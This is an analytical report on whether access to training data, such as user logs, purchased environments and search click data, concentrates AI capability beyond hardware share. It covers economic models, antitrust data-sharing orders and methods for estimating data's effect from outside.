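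### How long does an advantage last?

Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than the American leaders and, until recently, had a much weaker data industry. The gap between their models and the leaders' is therefore a rough guide to how quickly rivals can make up for both. Stanford University's AI Index, released in April 2026, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent*. In May 2023 it was 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points.

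Later results from Artificial Analysis show that the size of the gap depends on the test. Kimi K3 was two points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the July 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, but on the harder October version every Chinese model was at least eight points behind the leader. The scale changed between versions, so the gap may not have grown. But rivals may find it easier to catch up on skills that benchmarks have long tested, where tasks are plentiful, than on newer skills.

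An advantage can outlast any single dataset if the leader keeps adding new data. Suppose better data multiplies the leader's effective compute by r each year, and rivals need L years to match each improvement. The leader's multiplier over its rivals then stays at:

m = r^L

Patel and Han measured r at about 1.5 for public web text. If rivals are half a year to a year behind, as Huxiu estimates for China's data market, the multiplier m is between 1.2 and 1.5. If environments improve faster than web text did, say threefold a year, the same delay puts m between 1.7 and 3. Nobody has measured r for environments, and the formula assumes that rivals can eventually match every improvement.

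The assumption that rivals can get equivalent data is weakest for live user feedback. A rival with few users can pay contractors to react to its model, but contractors may react differently from customers who need the work done.

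## Does access to data concentrate AI capability independently of hardware share?

Developers with few users usually have few chips too, so the companies that would find live user feedback hardest to replace are often already behind on compute. AI capability is more concentrated than chip ownership if data advantages mostly go to the developers with the most chips, and less concentrated if they mostly go to smaller developers.

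### Effective share

A developer's effective share is its effective compute divided by the total for all developers:

s_i = (m_i × C_i) / Σ_j (m_j × C_j)

C_i is developer i's training compute, and m_i is its compute multiplier, measured against the same ordinary data for every developer. If all developers have the same multiplier, it cancels out and the shares equal hardware shares.

Competition economists summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. It runs from near 0, if there are many tiny companies, to 10,000, if there is only one. If four developers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the training compute, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The table shows what happens if one of them has data that gives it a multiplier of 3.

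| Developer with the multiplier of 3 | Effective shares, in the same order | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3,000 |
| The largest | 67%, 17%, 11%, 6% | about 4,880 |
| The second | 25%, 56%, 13%, 6% | about 3,980 |
| The third | 29%, 21%, 43%, 7% | about 3,160 |
| The smallest | 33%, 25%, 17%, 25% | about 2,640 |

A small increase in one developer's effective compute raises the index if that developer's percentage share is above the index divided by 100, which is 30% here, and lowers it if the share is below that. A large multiplier can carry a small developer past this threshold. As the smallest developer's multiplier grows, the index falls until the multiplier reaches about 3.2, then rises. It returns to 3,000 at a multiplier of 6.7 and reaches about 3,570 at 10, when that developer, with a tenth of the chips, has 53% of the effective compute.

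The index can also change little when a different company takes the lead. Epoch AI has estimated the computing capacity that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. If each devoted the same fraction to training, the index for these five would be about 2,220. If better data then doubled Anthropic's effective compute, Anthropic would move from third place to first, but the index would rise only to about 2,360. Finding out which company is ahead therefore requires the individual shares as well.

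### Why data may follow the chips

Serving users takes compute and produces logs, so a developer that can answer a billion requests a day has more chances to see how people respond than one that has to limit usage.

AI companies can buy both compute and data. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. The $1 billion that the company once discussed spending on training environments in a year is less than 1% of its cash. Few companies can sign compute contracts of that size, and those that can will seldom have to pass up a dataset because of its price. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) identifies compute, data and talent as the key inputs to large AI models. It describes economies of scale that could push the market towards concentration, but also fierce competition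 among the leaders.

Better products also draw more users, whose logs improve the products further. Internet companies had a similar loop in the 2000s and 2010s. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper that compares competition in AI with that era, lists data feedback loops among the forces that can tip a market towards one company. Once the loop is running, customers may stay with the leader even if a newcomer builds a better product.

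### When does a data lead last?

The fullest theory of this loop comes from the economists Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*. They model firms that compete for customers over time and improve their products by learning from them. In across-user learning, a firm pools the data of many customers to improve the product for everyone. In within-user learning, it learns one customer's habits and improves the product for that customer alone.

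A chatbot that remembers a user's past conversations is doing within-user learning. The memory gives that user a reason to stay, but it doesn't make the chatbot more attractive to anyone else. Only across-user learning can raise a developer's compute multiplier, because only it improves the model itself.

Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that improving a product with user data does not always create network effects, in which each user gains when others join. Where it does, the effects are usually weaker than those of a telephone or social network. Someone who leaves a social network without their friends loses touch with them, so everyone may stay on a poor network because everyone else does. Someone who switches to a better chatbot gets better answers at once, even if nobody follows. Other people's choices matter to that user only if their data will improve the product while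 the user is still subscribed.

The size of a lead in data-driven product value depends on how much each additional unit of data improves the product. Suppose 100 units of data add 10 points to a product's value, and the leader has all 100 while a newcomer has 10. If every unit is worth the same, the newcomer gains 1 point and trails by 9. If the first 10 units add 8 points and the other 90 add 2, it trails by only 2. In the second case, the newcomer also learns much more from its next customer than the leader does, so it can afford to charge that customer less. As Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?*, a company with less data but more scope to learn can therefore win.

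They also say a lasting lead requires that the data keep its value and that rivals can neither find substitutes nor copy the improvements by looking at the product. User logs for AI models meet these conditions only in part, because some go stale within hours and rivals can buy substitutes or train on a model's answers. A developer therefore must retain its users to maintain its lead.

Additional data can stay useful for longer when rare cases matter. Hagiu and Wright's example is a system that warns drivers of collisions. Moderate use may be enough to make it 90% accurate, but reaching 99.99% takes far more, and the last few points matter most because lives depend on them. The same may be true of software agents that work for hours without supervision. If customers will hand over a job only when the agent almost never fails, logs of unusual failures could stay useful long after more data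 on ordinary cases has stopped improving the model.

A huge archive may also contain none of the data a new product needs. In 2015 the founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email (unrelated to Musk's xAI), said Google had no useful data for this job. Gmail and Google Calendar held records of people talking to people, but x.ai needed to know how people reply to a software agent.

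### What weakens the link between chips and data

A company can collect logs without owning the chips that serve its users. When Cursor offered other developers' models in its editor, much of the computation ran on its suppliers' hardware, while Cursor observed how programmers used the results. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) describes similar specialisation across the industry, with large platforms supplying money and computing infrastructure while independent developers concentrate on models and applications. Jonathan Barnett, a legal scholar, argues against early regulatory intervention because this division of labour is most likely efficient.

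Large developers also can't train on all the logs their chips produce, because most business customers don't allow it. Even keeping records can drive customers away. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to the data-retention rules for its Fable model. Anthropic kept those records to detect misuse, but customers who dislike that would presumably dislike training on the records even more.

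None of this shows how strong the loop is in practice. No AI developer has published how its models improve as it gains users, but economists have measured the equivalent effect for search engines.

### Evidence from web search

When people who type the same search keep skipping the first link and clicking the third, a search engine learns to move the third link up. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches, so it gets far more of this click data than anyone else. Critics say this keeps rivals from catching up, while Google says extra data soon stops helping.

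Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested these claims in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, using logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They sampled 43,991 search terms that did not appear in Bing's records from the previous year and followed each for twelve months. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

A simple comparison of common and rare searches would mislead. Many people search for "facebook.com", and it is also very easy to answer. Allcott and colleagues therefore compared each search term with itself as its searches accumulated. Interest in a news story also fades, which lowers clicks even if the results are as good as before. To remove this effect, they counted only the changes in the click-through rate that came from a new link taking the top place. They then fitted this curve:

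r = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here r is the click-through rate, n is the number of earlier searches for the same term, α is the starting rate, β sets the size of the gain and θ sets the shape of the curve. If θ is 0, every extra search adds the same amount, and if θ is 1, every doubling of searches adds the same amount. The estimates are 0.95 for θ and 0.0056 for β. On this curve, the click-through rate keeps rising with more searches, but each search adds less than the one before. Going from 1 search to 10 adds about 1.4 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes 9,000 more searches instead of 9, adds about 2.0.

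Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data, though Google has about eight times Bing's share of American desktop searches. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. The estimate relies on new search terms, which seldom become very popular, and assumes that data affects clicks only by changing which results appear and in what order. Three of the five economists have worked at Microsoft Research, and another has been a litigation consultant for Google.

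Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied the same question with search data from Yahoo!. According to Allcott's paper, they found that going from 1 search to 5,000 raised the click-through rate by 3 to 5 points, somewhat less than the 6.1 points on Allcott's curve. They also found that an engine learns more from each search when it has more data about the person searching. A click on a page about snakes after a search for "python" is more informative if the engine has data showing that the user isn't a programmer. They conclude that studies which count only searches may underestimate the advantage of scale. Chatbot developers may benefit in the same way, because they see long conversations and often a user's whole history.

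In Allcott's experiment with 2,354 internet users, people also responded weakly to quality. For some who agreed to try Bing, a browser extension reversed the order of its results. They noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points. Allcott and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which more users bring more data, better results and then more users. The loop strengthened the effect of market changes by only about 1%.

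Programmers may be quicker than search users to leave for a better product, since a better coding model saves them hours of work and they can switch within minutes. Their data may also be useful more broadly, because a click mostly improves the results for one search term, whereas a record of a repaired program may improve a model's work on other programs. Both differences could make the feedback loop stronger in AI than in search. But fast switching also lets a newcomer with a better model take users, and their future logs, from the leader.

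### What logarithmic returns imply for AI

Suppose that returns to data in AI have the shape that Allcott found in search. Small gains from extra data would still matter, because returns to compute are logarithmic too. If a model's score is

a + b × log₁₀(C) + c × log₁₀(D)

where D is the amount of useful data and c is the number of points that a tenfold increase in data adds, we can rewrite it as a + b × log₁₀(C × D^(c/b)). Effective compute is then:

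E = C × D^(c/b)

If tenfold compute adds b points and tenfold data adds c points, a developer with ten times a rival's data has a compute multiplier of 10^(c/b). When b is 20, the multiplier is about 1.26 if c is 2 and about 2 if c is 6.

In the example with four developers, suppose that c/b is 0.3 and each developer's data is proportional to its compute. The index rises from 3,000 to about 3,260. If the data shares are reversed, so that the developer with the fewest chips has the most data, the index falls to about 2,760. Both changes are small compared with the rise to 4,880 when the largest developer had a threefold multiplier. With returns of this kind, user feedback would add only modestly to the concentration that comes from hardware.

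A much larger effect would require data that rivals can't approximate by collecting more of the kinds they already have, such as the record of an expert's working steps that Forethought describes. The formula above treats all data as interchangeable, so it wouldn't capture this effect.

### Can chips replace data?

The formula also assumes a particular production function, the economists' term for how much output a set of inputs yields. The Cursor deal suggested that compute and data are complements. They would instead be substitutes if more of one could make up for a lack of the other. The table shows a merger between two invented companies, one with 9 units of compute and 1 of data, the other with 1 of compute and 9 of data.

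| How the inputs combine | Chip-rich company | Data-rich company | Both after merging | Data only, no chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes: C + D | 10 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| In between: √(C × D) | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Perfect complements: the smaller of C and D | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

If compute and data are perfect substitutes, the merged company achieves the same total as the two did separately. If they are perfect complements, the merger raises the total from 2 to 10. The last column shows the data-rich company without its one unit of compute. Its data is then useless to it unless compute and data are perfect substitutes.

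Effective share is defined on the assumption that data adds nothing without compute. It is m multiplied by C, so a company with no compute has an effective share of zero, however good its data is.

Most of the evidence suggests that data and compute are complements in the short run. Zeng's saturated model gained little from extra compute without new environments, and Cursor and SpaceX each sought what the other had. Over a longer period, data and compute become closer substitutes, since a developer can use compute to generate and check its own tasks. Data is a weaker substitute for compute, because it can reduce the compute a developer needs but not eliminate it.

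A company with data can narrow this gap by renting chips, though Cursor's experience suggests it can't always rent enough. A dataset owner without chips can sell the data, license it to a favoured developer or withhold it. That gives the owner some influence over who leads, which differs from having a strong model itself.

### Can governments make leaders share?

If data advantages concentrate capability, a government could order the leader to share its data. Two such orders now apply to Google's search engine, and the effect of each depends heavily on its details.

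In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share data about its web index and "user-side data" with qualified competitors, according to MLex's *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit* (2026). Google must also license its search results and text advertisements to them. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that a technical committee will oversee the sharing, including the privacy protections, and that for six years Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app.

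The legal reasoning depends on the data loop. According to a commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the judge regarded the scale Google gained through its monopoly as a "fruit" of the violation, which the law required him to take away. Because the order removes an advantage gained by breaking the law, it sets no general rule that companies with large datasets must share them.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the sharing until the appeal is over. He refused on 7 May because the sharing was still months away and so couldn't yet cause harm, but he left Google free to ask again, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The government has also appealed, because the order lets Google keep paying Apple and others a share of its advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak,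 Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They still disagree about what the existing order requires, and Google objects that the enforcers' plans go beyond what the judge decided, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

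Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair terms. This duty does not depend on a finding that Google broke the law. Google met the deadline with a dataset that almost nobody bought. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes why. Google released the data quarterly, and it was on average four and a half months old when a buyer received it. It showed a user's country but no finer location. To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months.

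Google's privacy rule withheld the most useful data, the rare queries that rivals couldn't have learned about for themselves. In Allcott's Bing logs, over 38.7% of searches were for terms that people searched for fewer than 100 times in a year. A small search engine has the least data of its own on these terms. On Allcott's curve, the first 30 searches for a term raise the click-through rate by about 2 points, as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 searches.

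On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, specified the search data that Google must share with rivals. They will get daily records, including the regional locations and rare queries that Google had wanted to exclude, for up to five years and at a price based on Google's costs. AI chatbots that offer search are also eligible. Google must start sharing in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Before sharing data with a recipient, Google may assess whether that recipient poses serious security or privacy risks. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, says the decision would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation, and that it endangers trade secrets and national security (AP's *EU forces Google to share search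 data and open Android* (2026)).

Allcott and colleagues simulated a data-sharing rule for the American desktop search market. Google's share stayed at 88.9%, and users gained about one cent each per year. Removing user obstacles, such as inattention and mistaken beliefs about Bing, lowered Google's share to 75.8%. Adding data sharing lowered it by less than half a percentage point more. Sharing had little effect because Bing improved only slightly and most people never noticed.

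The simulation measures who wins customers, which is only part of what matters for AI capability. A developer with shared data would have a better model even if customers didn't notice. On Allcott's estimate, quality would rise by about a twentieth, from 23.5% to 24.8%, so the effect on capability would be small but not zero.

Sharing can also weaken the incentive to collect data. In Hagiu and Wright's theory, companies offer low prices partly because each new customer teaches them something their rivals don't know. If they have to share what they learn, a new customer is worth less to them, and prices may rise. Hagiu and Wright warn that sharing rules may hurt customers overall. Recipients may also come to depend on the leader. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, by Lei, Chen and Sen, studies a smaller search product that lost access to a market leader's search suggestions.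 They raise the possibility that long reliance on such data slows a company's efforts to build its own.

Both orders concern search, so they don't cover a developer's training environments or its records of coding sessions and ordinary conversations, which seem to be the data that matters most for today's models. A similar rule for AI would also have to specify which data developers must share, because old logs would be of little use to rivals.

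### Data holders that a chip count misses

Analysts who worry about one group gaining political power through AI often track who is buying chips. This method works for most developers, since a company with almost no compute has almost no effective share. It fails when a holder of valuable data partners with a chip owner, because no hardware is transferred.

Mergers and exclusive contracts are the most visible examples of data access concentrating capability independently of hardware share. In the table above, merging a chip-rich company with a data-rich one raised their combined output from 2 to 10 without adding chips, assuming the inputs were perfect complements. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was a milder case. A similar deal would be more worrying if the buyer already had the best model as well as the most chips, because the data would then widen an existing lead.

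A company can also gain on its rivals by cutting off their supply of data. It might buy a vendor that several developers depend on, stop selling access to its own model, or close its platform to outsiders as X did. These steps lower its rivals' effective share without improving its own model.

Of all data holders, states are the easiest to miss when counting corporate chips. They have police video, health and tax records, satellite images and military data, and they can compel companies to hand over more. They can also decide who gets access without setting a price. Suppose a government gives its records only to the smallest of the four developers in our first example, and the records multiply that developer's effective compute by 10 in one field, such as surveillance. The developer still has 10% of the chips but now has 53% of the effective compute for surveillance.

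In the Chinese face-recognition industry that Beraja and colleagues studied, by contrast, police contracts went to so many firms that an index of concentration among developers would have changed little. The state still gained, because it was a customer of the whole industry. Data held by a state can therefore concentrate the ability to use AI against a population without affecting concentration among the companies that build it.

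Analysts should therefore watch for sole access to data and for narrow fields. One warning sign would be a government giving a single developer exclusive use of records that nobody else can collect, especially if that developer already has enough chips to train on them. Its lead might not appear on general benchmarks, because it would be greatest at tasks such as tracking people or predicting unrest, which public tests rarely measure.

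## How can analysts estimate the effect of data from outside?

Developers can measure the effect of their private data by training one model with it and another without it, but they keep the results to themselves. Outside analysts have to rely on test scores, spending, experiments on open models, sudden changes in who has access to data, and company disclosures.

### Distance from the compute line

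The easiest method uses published scores. The analyst collects the benchmark scores and estimated training compute of models released at about the same time, plots score against the logarithm of compute, and fits a straight line. The line gives the score expected from compute alone. A model's residual, Δ, is its vertical distance from the line, and the line's slope, b, converts the residual into a multiplier, m = 10^(Δ/b).

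Suppose ten times as much compute adds 6 points on some index, and a model scores 3 points above the trend line. Its multiplier is 10^(3/6), or about 3.2. If that 3-point residual could be wrong by 3 points either way, the true residual is between 0 and 6 points, and the multiplier is between 1 and 10.

An error of this size is realistic. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on its capabilities index, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 6 points, the top of the range would correspond to 14 times as much compute as the bottom. Closed developers rarely publish their training compute, so the analyst has to estimate that too. If a model used twice as much compute as the analyst thinks, its true multiplier is half the estimate.

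When the model with less compute scores higher, analysts can estimate a minimum compute gap without knowing the slope. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, so xAI would have needed more than five times OpenAI's compute to match GPT-5 with the methods and data xAI had then. That figure covers everything the two companies did differently, including anything either learned from other models' answers, so a residual does not measure data alone.

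The line can also hide a data advantage. Suppose a score equals a + 6 × log₁₀(C) + 2 × log₁₀(D), where C is compute and D is the amount of useful data, and developers with ten times the compute also have ten times the data. The fitted slope is then 8 instead of 6. A developer with ten times its rival's compute and data falls on the line, even though its extra data adds 2 points, equivalent to multiplying its compute by 2.2. The method detects only a data advantage that is unusual for a developer with that much compute.

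Comparing a model's multipliers in two domains cancels out errors in the estimate of its compute. Suppose a model is 3 points above the line on coding and 1 point below it on image tests, and both lines have a slope of 6. The multipliers are 3.2 and 0.68, a ratio of 4.6. If the analyst has underestimated the model's compute by a factor of three, correcting the error cuts both multipliers to a third, but the ratio stays at 4.6. A high ratio suggests an advantage specific to coding, such as better tasks or logs, though a training method that suits code would have the same effect.

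Averaging across domains would hide differences in progress between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of progress before and after reasoning models arrived, and the one based on WeirdML V2, a coding test, shows no acceleration. The test allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests progress may not have sped up there because developers had not aimed their RL at such conditions.

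A developer can avoid much of the guesswork because it knows its own scaling curve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2026 model on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The scaling curve for its 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model, so the gain is about 3. Because some improvements help more at larger scale, the company also trains a model with the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ FLOP, the previous year's amount. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at the old scale is 2.5. Davidson urges companies to publish these figures, which would combine the effects of data and algorithms unless the company changed only the data.

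### What developers spend on data

Spending gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on test scores. A developer that spends its budget well moves money between data and compute until the last dollar buys the same gain in either. If the score equals a + b × log₁₀(C) + c × log₁₀(D), the last dollar of compute adds an amount proportional to b divided by compute spending, and the last dollar of data adds an amount proportional to c divided by data spending. Setting them equal gives:

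c / b = data spending / compute spending

The ratio c/b is the exponent in the formula for effective compute, E = C × D^(c/b). The analyst therefore needs only two figures from one developer for the same period.

Public figures rarely match that well. Barber and Denain compared the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Dividing one company's figure by the other's, for illustration only, gives a ratio of 0.053. Doubling the data would then multiply effective compute by 2^0.053, equivalent to about 4% more compute, and ten times the data would be equivalent to about 13% more.

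Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz, so its adjusted costs were about $15 billion. The $1 billion it discussed spending on environments over a year comes to $250 million a quarter, or 1.7% of those costs. Research compute is only part of the costs, so the ratio of environment spending to research compute should be higher. If research compute were a third of the total, the ratio would be about 5%, close to the mixed figure. Nobody has confirmed that Anthropic spent the $1 billion, and its budget for a year that began in late 2025 may be a poor guide to spending in a later quarter.

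The answer also depends on which compute the analyst counts. Barber and Denain compare a typical task price of $200 to $2,000 with the $2,400 of compute that Mechanize estimated for training on each task. If the analyst counts only the compute for RL on purchased tasks, the ratio of task price to compute cost is between 0.08 and 0.83, and doubling the supply of tasks is worth 6% to 78% more RL compute. Mechanize sells tasks, and a lower estimate of compute per task would raise the ratio.

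This method measures the value of a little more data, which can be much smaller than the value of all the data a developer has. Suppose a developer buys four batches of tasks for $100 million each. The first improves its model as much as $900 million of extra compute would, the second as much as $400 million, the third $200 million and the fourth $100 million. It stops there because a fifth batch would be worth less than its price. The developer has spent $400 million on data worth $1.6 billion in compute, and without any tasks its RL compute would be useless.

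The method almost entirely misses user logs because they are a by-product of serving customers, so a developer records the cost of collecting them as a cost of running its product. An analyst could instead estimate what the logs would cost to buy. Chinese developers reportedly pay $150 to $440 for a record of what a user did in an application. At that price, a million comparable records a year would be worth $150 million to $440 million, although such a large supply would probably push the price down.

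Work done inside a company is also hard to see. Meta's 3,000 engineers assigned to building tasks would cost $1.2 billion a year if each earned $400,000, roughly what Mechanize pays. That is more than Anthropic's reported budget for environments, and it would appear in the accounts as salaries.

Developers may also be unable to buy as much data as they want. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main limit on the supply of tasks was the difficulty of keeping quality high while making more. If developers would buy more good tasks at the current price but can't get them, an extra task is worth more than it costs, and the spending ratio is too low. Exclusive contracts raise the ratio, because part of the price pays for keeping the data from rivals.

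### Experiments on open models

Analysts can run an ablation, which does not assume that developers spend wisely. They use one published recipe to train models on two datasets at several compute budgets, then compare the scaling curves. The recipes and public corpora are free, so the main cost is compute.

Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A fair comparison of two corpora might require training three model sizes three times each on both corpora, or 18 runs at every budget.

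| Compute per run (FLOP) | Cost of one run | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | $14 | $250 |
| 10²² | $14,000 | $250,000 |
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | $25 million |
| 10²⁶ | $139 million | $2.5 billion |

The experiment that gave public web text a multiplier of 12 between 2019 and 2025 covered only the first row. A university laboratory could afford runs at 10²² FLOP, and a government institute could afford runs at 10²⁴. The larger runs would test the trend that Mizrahi and colleagues fitted, which predicts that a developer should keep about 40% of its web text at 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 4% at 10²⁰. If models trained on a strict selection still performed better at 10²⁴, the fear that filtering stops working in big models would look exaggerated.

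Training environments need a different experiment. Mercor showed that its tasks improved an open model but did not compare them with free tasks, so an analyst could do that. One copy of the model would train on 2,000 purchased tasks, and other copies would train on free tasks from GitHub with one, two, four and eight times as much compute. If the copy with eight times the compute matched the copy trained on purchased tasks, the purchased tasks would have a multiplier of 8. If it fell short, the analyst could report only that the multiplier was above 8.

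With 64 rollouts per task, 500,000 tokens per rollout and $6 per million tokens, one pass through 2,000 tasks costs $384,000. The whole experiment uses 16 times that much compute, which costs about $6 million, and the tasks add $2 million at $1,000 each. A smaller model or shorter rollouts would cut the cost considerably.

The main bias is that an analyst can buy tasks that vendors sell to anyone, but not a developer's exclusive tasks or its logs, which may be better. The open model may also have learned the relevant skill already, perhaps from a leading model's answers, which would make any new data look less useful. And an ablation at 10²⁴ FLOP is still two orders of magnitude below the 10²⁶ FLOP in the last row.

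### Before and after a change in access

Sometimes a developer gains or loses data at a known date. An event study compares its progress before and after with the progress of similar developers that the change did not affect:

effect = (A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before)

If the affected developer's average score rises by 12 points in the year after a purchase and the other developers' average rises by 9, the estimated effect is 3 points. Release dates, benchmark scores, takeovers and changes in companies' terms are public. The main source of bias is that companies seldom change only their data. SpaceX, for example, got Cursor's engineers and training methods along with its logs.

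Anthropic's switch to training on consumers' chats by default looks like a cleaner test. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to opt out. METR, which evaluated the company from the inside, estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

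The new logs are unlikely to explain the start of that speed-up. Anthropic had to collect and process conversations and then train on them before they could improve a released model, which takes months. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

The choice of comparison group could also produce a false effect. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have sped up when it scaled up RL. If so, a comparison with OpenAI would wrongly attribute Anthropic's later gain from RL to its new terms.

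Analysts can also check whether scores jump once or start rising faster. One new batch of data should produce a single jump, while a steady supply that keeps improving could steepen the trend. METR argued against a jump alone in Anthropic's scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump with the company's largest model, Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper, also fits well. There are so few models that several shapes fit the same points.

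Fast progress makes small effects hard to find. On dprkay's reading of the chart, Anthropic's scores rise by about 29 points a year, so a 3-point gain equals just over five weeks of ordinary progress, and a one-month delay in a release could hide it.

An event study of a developer losing a supplier measures the loss that remains after the developer has found substitutes. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach in March 2026, and in May it assigned its 3,000 engineers to build tasks. If Meta's coding scores did not fall, Mercor's tasks might have contributed little, or Meta might have spent heavily to replace them. An analyst would need to know Meta's spending to distinguish these explanations.

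The European order requiring Google to share search data is a better test because analysts know that sharing must begin in January 2027 and can publish predictions before then. The best comparison would track a rival search engine's answers to rare queries inside and outside the European Union. Any improvement the rival made for everyone would appear in both places and cancel out.

Even so, the effect may be small. Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a change of that size takes about 17,000 searches in each group. Search companies keep their click records private, so the analyst would have to recruit users, as Allcott's team did, or pay people to rate the results. The result would also apply only to search, not to coding environments.

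### What companies and inside evaluators disclose

A company that offers shares to the public must describe its business under laws that punish false statements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, has made its compute much easier to estimate. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. These leases limit how much compute the company can use in the years they cover, though they don't show how many FLOP went into any one model.

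Filings by data sellers reveal some of the spending that buyers don't disclose. Reddit, for example, reports revenue from data licences, though its customers don't publish what they pay. An analyst could add up such figures from several sellers, but private vendors such as Surge AI have no duty to publish accounts.

Evaluators with inside access can see figures that outsiders have to guess. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. An outsider fitting a trend line to compute could not have ruled out that explanation.

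The acceleration must then come mostly from software, which includes data. METR guesses that AI assistance caused 80% of the acceleration, but we can't infer from that figure how the assistance worked. AI agents may have written better training code, or they may have built more and better training environments, as Cursor's agents did for Grok 4.5. In the second case, an analyst could attribute the same gain to AI assistance or to data.

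METR's estimate of the speed-up also varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 times across reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks. It is 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

The evidence that would narrow these ranges is mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster, which leaves unclear whether those details concern data, algorithms or something else. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see what kinds of evidence it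 used to reach its conclusions.

### Reading a loss curve

Analysts can learn more about pre-training from OpenAI's record of pre-training loss than from any filing. OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in the test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

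Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Converting this into growth in effective compute requires knowing how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers log-perplexity. The new pace equals a 1,300-fold rise in effective compute each year if that figure is 0.05, and a 36-fold rise if it is 0.1. Dividing by the growth in actual compute would leave the multiplier from data and methods, but OpenAI's chart doesn't give the training compute of each model. Raschka would like to see the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis.

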